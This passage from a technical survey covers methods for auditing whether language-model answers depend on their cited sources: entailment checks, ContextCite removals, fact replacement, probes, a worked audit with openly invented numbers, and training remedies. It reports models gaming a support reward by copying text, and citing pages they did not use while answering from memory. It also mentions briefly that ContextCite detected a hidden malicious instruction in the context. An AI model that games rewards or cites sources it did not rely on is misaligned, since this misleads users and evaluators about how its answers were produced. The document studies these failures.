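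Rewarding accurate reports is more promising. The developer would remove or alter a document, measure how the answer changes, and reward the model for predicting that change in a separate report. Zeng and colleagues used this kind of training for prompt edits. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that training models to describe their decisions could make their reasoning traces more accurate without rewarding or penalizing the traces themselves.

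The reports could be no more accurate than the measurements used to train them. If the developer used leave-one-out influence as the target, a model given two copies of a news article would learn to say that neither mattered, because removing one leaves the other in place. Training only on hints, such as an answer attributed to a Stanford professor, could teach a model to mention those hints and little else. Zaman and Srivastava raise a similar concern and recommend rewarding models for revealing real influences rather than artificial ones.

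## Checking whether an answer is grounded in its sources

People often call an answer grounded once someone has confirmed that the cited pages support it. Most users assume more than that. Grounding combines three claims, which need separate checks:

1. **Support:** the cited sources support what the answer says.
2. **Dependence:** the answer would have been different if those sources had been different.
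3. **Weight:** the sources deserve the influence they had.

None of these implies another. If a model answers 74 °C from memory and cites the government page, the page supports the answer, but the answer doesn't depend on it. If the model mistakes the page's beef temperature for the chicken temperature, its answer depends on the page without being supported by it. If a forum post mistakenly gives 47 °C and the model follows and cites it instead of the government page, the post supports the answer and the answer depends on it, but the model should not have preferred the post.

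| Check | What the auditor needs | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment scoring | The sentence and the cited page | One call to a checking model per sentence | Accepts unsupported sentences |
| Removing documents | Reruns with chosen documents missing, and often the probability of a given text | One run per document, or a few dozen random removals | Misses a source when memory or another page supplies the same fact |
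| Replacing a fact | Reruns with edited documents | One extra run per fact | Mistakes doubt about the false fact for neglect of the page |
| Attention and gradients | The model's internal calculations | Little more than one run | Credits text that had little effect |
| Probes | Internal states and labelled training examples | Thousands of answers for training, then very little | Detects a change without identifying its source |

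The first check tests whether the sources support the answer, and the others test whether the answer depends on the sources. None tests how much weight a source deserves, which requires outside evidence of how reliable the source is on that kind of claim.

### Scoring support

In entailment scoring, software splits the answer into sentences or smaller claims and gives each one to a checking model along with the cited page. The model estimates the probability that the page supports the claim, and the software accepts the claim if the probability passes a threshold, often 0.5.

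The best checkers are useful but make many mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested their company's checker on 29,320 claims that people had labelled. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, level with the best published system, while guessing would score 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Used alone, two of the checker's models each accepted about 89% of supported claims but rejected only about 67% of unsupported ones. Performance also depended heavily on the material, ranging from 60% to 91% across the eleven datasets.

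Agreement between automatic judges and people also varies. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers reviewed 80 claims and agreed with the automatic judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge was more lenient. In law, *GANDR* (2026) reports that its checker gave the same verdict as two law-trained annotators on only 45.8% of claims, while *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between its judge and an expert, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The tasks differed, however. *GANDR* used four verdicts and sampled equally from each, so rare and difficult categories counted heavily. Its checker and annotators also often agreed that support was weak but labeled the weakness differently.

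The overall share of claims judged to be supported can look reliable even when the verdicts on individual claims are not. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two unrelated checkers scored 9,226 claims and rated 51% and 52% of them as supported, but disagreed on a quarter of the claims.

### ContextCite's random removals

Leave-one-out influence needs one run per document, which becomes expensive if the auditor wants a score for every sentence in a long text. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate all the scores from a few random removals:

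1. Split the supplied text into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Remove a random selection, on average half of them, and record the probability p that the model gives its original statement.
3. Repeat this, say, 32 times.
4. Fit the equation log[p / (1 − p)] = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where v is 1 if a source was present and 0 if it was missing.

Each weight w is that source's estimated influence. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which is appropriate because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

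ContextCite handles duplicates better than leave-one-out. In the earlier example with two copies of a news report, the answer has probability 0.2 with neither copy and 0.9 with one or both, so leave-one-out gives each copy a score of zero. The left side of the equation is −1.39 with neither copy and 2.20 otherwise. Fitting the equation to all four combinations without the LASSO penalty gives each copy a weight of 1.79, half the full difference. The fit is imperfect because an equation that only adds effects can't represent a case where either copy is enough, so it predicts a probability of 0.38 with neither copy instead of 0.2.

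Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite, using 32 removals, predicted the effects of further removals at least as well as leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity did. When they hid a malicious instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is a favourable case for the method, though, because nothing in the model's memory or the rest of the text would produce the same output.

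### Replacing a fact

A more direct test, which the planting studies left out, is to change the fact on the cited page and see whether the answer changes to match. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) ran this test on six small models with 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions with Wikipedia passages. They chose a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it everywhere in the passages, and asked again. A model that gave the new number had used the passages, and one that repeated the old number had used its memory. They discarded cases where the answer contained neither number.

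The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models, 89–100% of these answers still carried a citation, about the same rate as for answers from the passages.

The test is easy to get wrong. Abbas and colleagues first changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the rates. The test also applies only to answers that contain a suitable number. About 70% of answers did on ASQA, but under a quarter did on two other question sets.

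A bigger problem is that the result depends on how far the false date is from the true one:

| Distance of the false date | From memory, Qwen2.5-7B | From memory, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The original answers were the same in every row, so their origin can't explain the increase. More likely, the model answers from memory when it reads an absurd date. The test therefore measures whether the model accepts a particular false value, which only partly indicates whether it used the page when the page was right. A small, plausible change probably gives a better estimate of that.

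The figure for Qwen2.5-14B also depends on a judgement. In 140 cases, the model's answer included the passage's date, the date learned in training, and an objection that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages, which is defensible because the model clearly processed the passages. Excluding these cases would raise the rate from 13.3% to 20%. A user would probably prefer these answers to either of the two outcomes the test was designed to detect.

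### Attention, gradients and probes

Attention weights determine how much each word in the input contributes to the model's calculation at each step. The simplest attention method averages the weights for each source over the whole model. This method performed almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so an auditor can't assume that it works on a new model.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces a newer version that learns how much to count each part of the attention mechanism. According to *Jevidence* (2026), training adjusts these weights until they predict how the output changes when random parts of the input are missing. The method approximates removal with less compute, so it probably misses what removal misses.

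Gradient methods calculate how much a tiny change in each input word's numerical representation would alter the probability of the answer, then add up the results for each source. *TracLLM* (2025) found these scores too noisy to perform well. The effect of a tiny change is also a poor guide to the effect of removing a page or changing a figure.

The forecasting probe described earlier followed changes in the forecast better than the written reasoning did, but probes need a lot of training data. For two other models, Sarfati and colleagues trained each probe on 11,835 sampled answers.

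### Testing the dependence checks

To evaluate these methods, researchers need cases where they already know what the model relied on. The usual measures don't provide such cases. One removes the highest-scoring source and records the drop in the answer's probability, which is what leave-one-out calculates. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* points out that such measures favour methods built on the same operation.

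Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods, using their fact-replacement results as the ground truth. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passages, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Average score over six models |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's probabilities at the disputed number, with and without passages | 0.79 |
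| The same comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 |
| Entailment scoring | 0.51 |

ContextCite, which they ran on only one model, scored 0.51.

The entailment models failed in this experiment because they didn't notice changed numbers, which is a serious weakness in a fact-checking tool. The passages had been edited so that an answer from memory disagreed with the page it cited. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cited page contained the answer's number in none of the 35 answers from memory and in 96.5% of the others, so searching the page for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The paper instead explains the result by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a support check can't find the problem. That is true in ordinary use, but it can't explain a result on these edited passages.

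The best method mostly detects whether the model could answer without the passages, which isn't the same as whether it did. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages in 220 cases, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of them. Within those 220 cases, the method's score fell to 0.65. An auditor also wouldn't know in advance which number to examine, and checking every number in the answer lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.67 on the same model.

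*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* established ground truth another way, by training models on a known collection of cybersecurity documents. Each question then came with three passages from that collection and three that the model had never seen. Four removal-style methods, including ContextCite, did no better than about 52% at telling the two kinds apart. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it appears, because the labels show whether a passage was in the training data, and a model can still rely on a passage it was trained on.

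*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes testing measures of explanation faithfulness by editing a fact inside the model, so that researchers know which of two explanations gives the real reason for the model's answer. A good measure should score that explanation higher.

### A worked audit with invented numbers

Suppose a company audits its search assistant. All the figures here are invented. The auditor collects 50 answers with four cited sentences each, 200 sentences in all, and runs these tests:

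| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic support check, all 200 sentences | 180 accepted (90%) |
| Planting test, all 200 sentences | 28 citations move to the planted passage (14%) |
| Removing the cited page and its known copies, 60 random sentences | The claim disappears from 24 answers (40%) |
| Rerunning the same 60 with nothing changed | The claim disappears from 3 answers (5%) |

If the checker performs like the single models that Hobbs and Hinson tested, it wrongly rejects 11% of supported sentences and accepts a third of unsupported ones. It would then reject about 22 of 200 sentences even if all of them were supported, so the 20 rejections don't establish that any sentence lacks support. The 180 acceptances don't establish that those sentences are supported, either. Someone needs to read all 20 rejected sentences and a random sample of the accepted ones.

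For the planting test, the standard error is √(0.14 × 0.86 / 200), or about 2.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 19%. This assumes the 200 sentences are independent, but sentences in one answer share the same documents, so their results are probably correlated. If the correlation within an answer is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the interval widens to about 7 to 21%. Khan and Bhuyan account for this correlation by repeatedly resampling whole questions instead of single sentences.

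The auditor can conclude that a few copied words are enough to redirect about 14% of the citations. For the reasons given earlier, this doesn't mean that those citations were unfaithful or that the rest were faithful.

The removal test suggests that about 35% of the claims (the 40% that disappeared minus the 5% that disappear anyway) needed the cited page or one of its copies. With only 60 sentences, the interval is roughly 21 to 49%. The auditor can't conclude that the other 65% came from memory. Another retrieved page might have supplied the fact in different words, or the model might have followed the cited page while it was there. Changing the fact on the cited page for the 36 claims that survived removal would help identify those for which the model had followed that page.

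The failures from the two tests can't be added together either, because up to 20 of the 28 moved citations could belong to the sentences that failed the support check. Between 152 and 172 sentences therefore passed both tests. The auditor should report the actual overlap, but a sentence that passed both tests may still not depend on its sources.

The audit does not test the third claim. All four results could be the same even if every cited page were an unreliable forum post.

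### Remedies tested so far

**Rewarding support.** In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that training a model with a reward for the share of its sentences that the sources support led it to copy, because the easiest supported sentence to write is one taken from the source. In Qwen3.5-9B, training raised the reward from 87.1 to 98.9, but the share of copied words rose from 39% to 73% and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of expected short answers that its answers included fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. When the researchers penalised copying, the model instead declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

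Their own method gives credit to a sentence only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, the sentence adds something to the question, and the sources support it. It scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gets no credit for a good one beside it. Across four models and five question sets, the method reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Human annotators found a smaller improvement in Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of unsupported sentences fell by about a quarter, from 33.2% to 24.8%. One drawback was that the trained models declined to answer less often when the passages didn't contain the answer.

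This method checks whether a passage supports a sentence, not whether the model used the passage to write it. A sentence the model wrote from memory therefore gets full credit if a passage happens to agree with it.

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers doesn't teach it to depend on the sources it retrieves. Khan and Bhuyan saw this in search agents, and *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports medical agents that learned to retrieve evidence and then guess from memory. It proposes a reward that also accounts for faithfulness to the evidence.

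Another system, SelfCite, rewards a citation according to how the response's probability changes when the cited text is removed. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* warns that this can mislead when the model can produce the information without the source. If the model can give 74 °C without the government page, removing the page barely changes the response's probability. Citing the page then earns almost no reward, and the model could learn to drop a citation that readers would find useful.

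A system can also choose its evidence before it writes the final answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer once, used ContextCite to find the most influential sentences, and then had the model answer again with only those sentences as context. Accuracy improved on both question sets. This method limits which sources the second answer can draw on, but the model can still use its memory, and mistakes in the first answer carry over into the selection.

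When the writing model sees more of each source, the sources support a larger share of its claims. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, showing a small model longer extracts (up to 1,500 characters) raised the share of supported claims from 0.42 to 0.65 when the sources were known to be relevant, and from 0.44 to 0.61 when they came from a search. These figures are from the second checker, and the first showed the same pattern.

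A product could warn readers about citations that the model appears not to have used. Abbas and colleagues calculated that if missing an unused source is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging helps only when the share of flags that are right exceeds 1 / (1 + c). When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which their best detector missed at 45%. When a miss is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 17%. Flagging would then reduce the total error, weighted by severity, by 46% for Qwen2.5-14B, but readers would have to check 35% of its claims.
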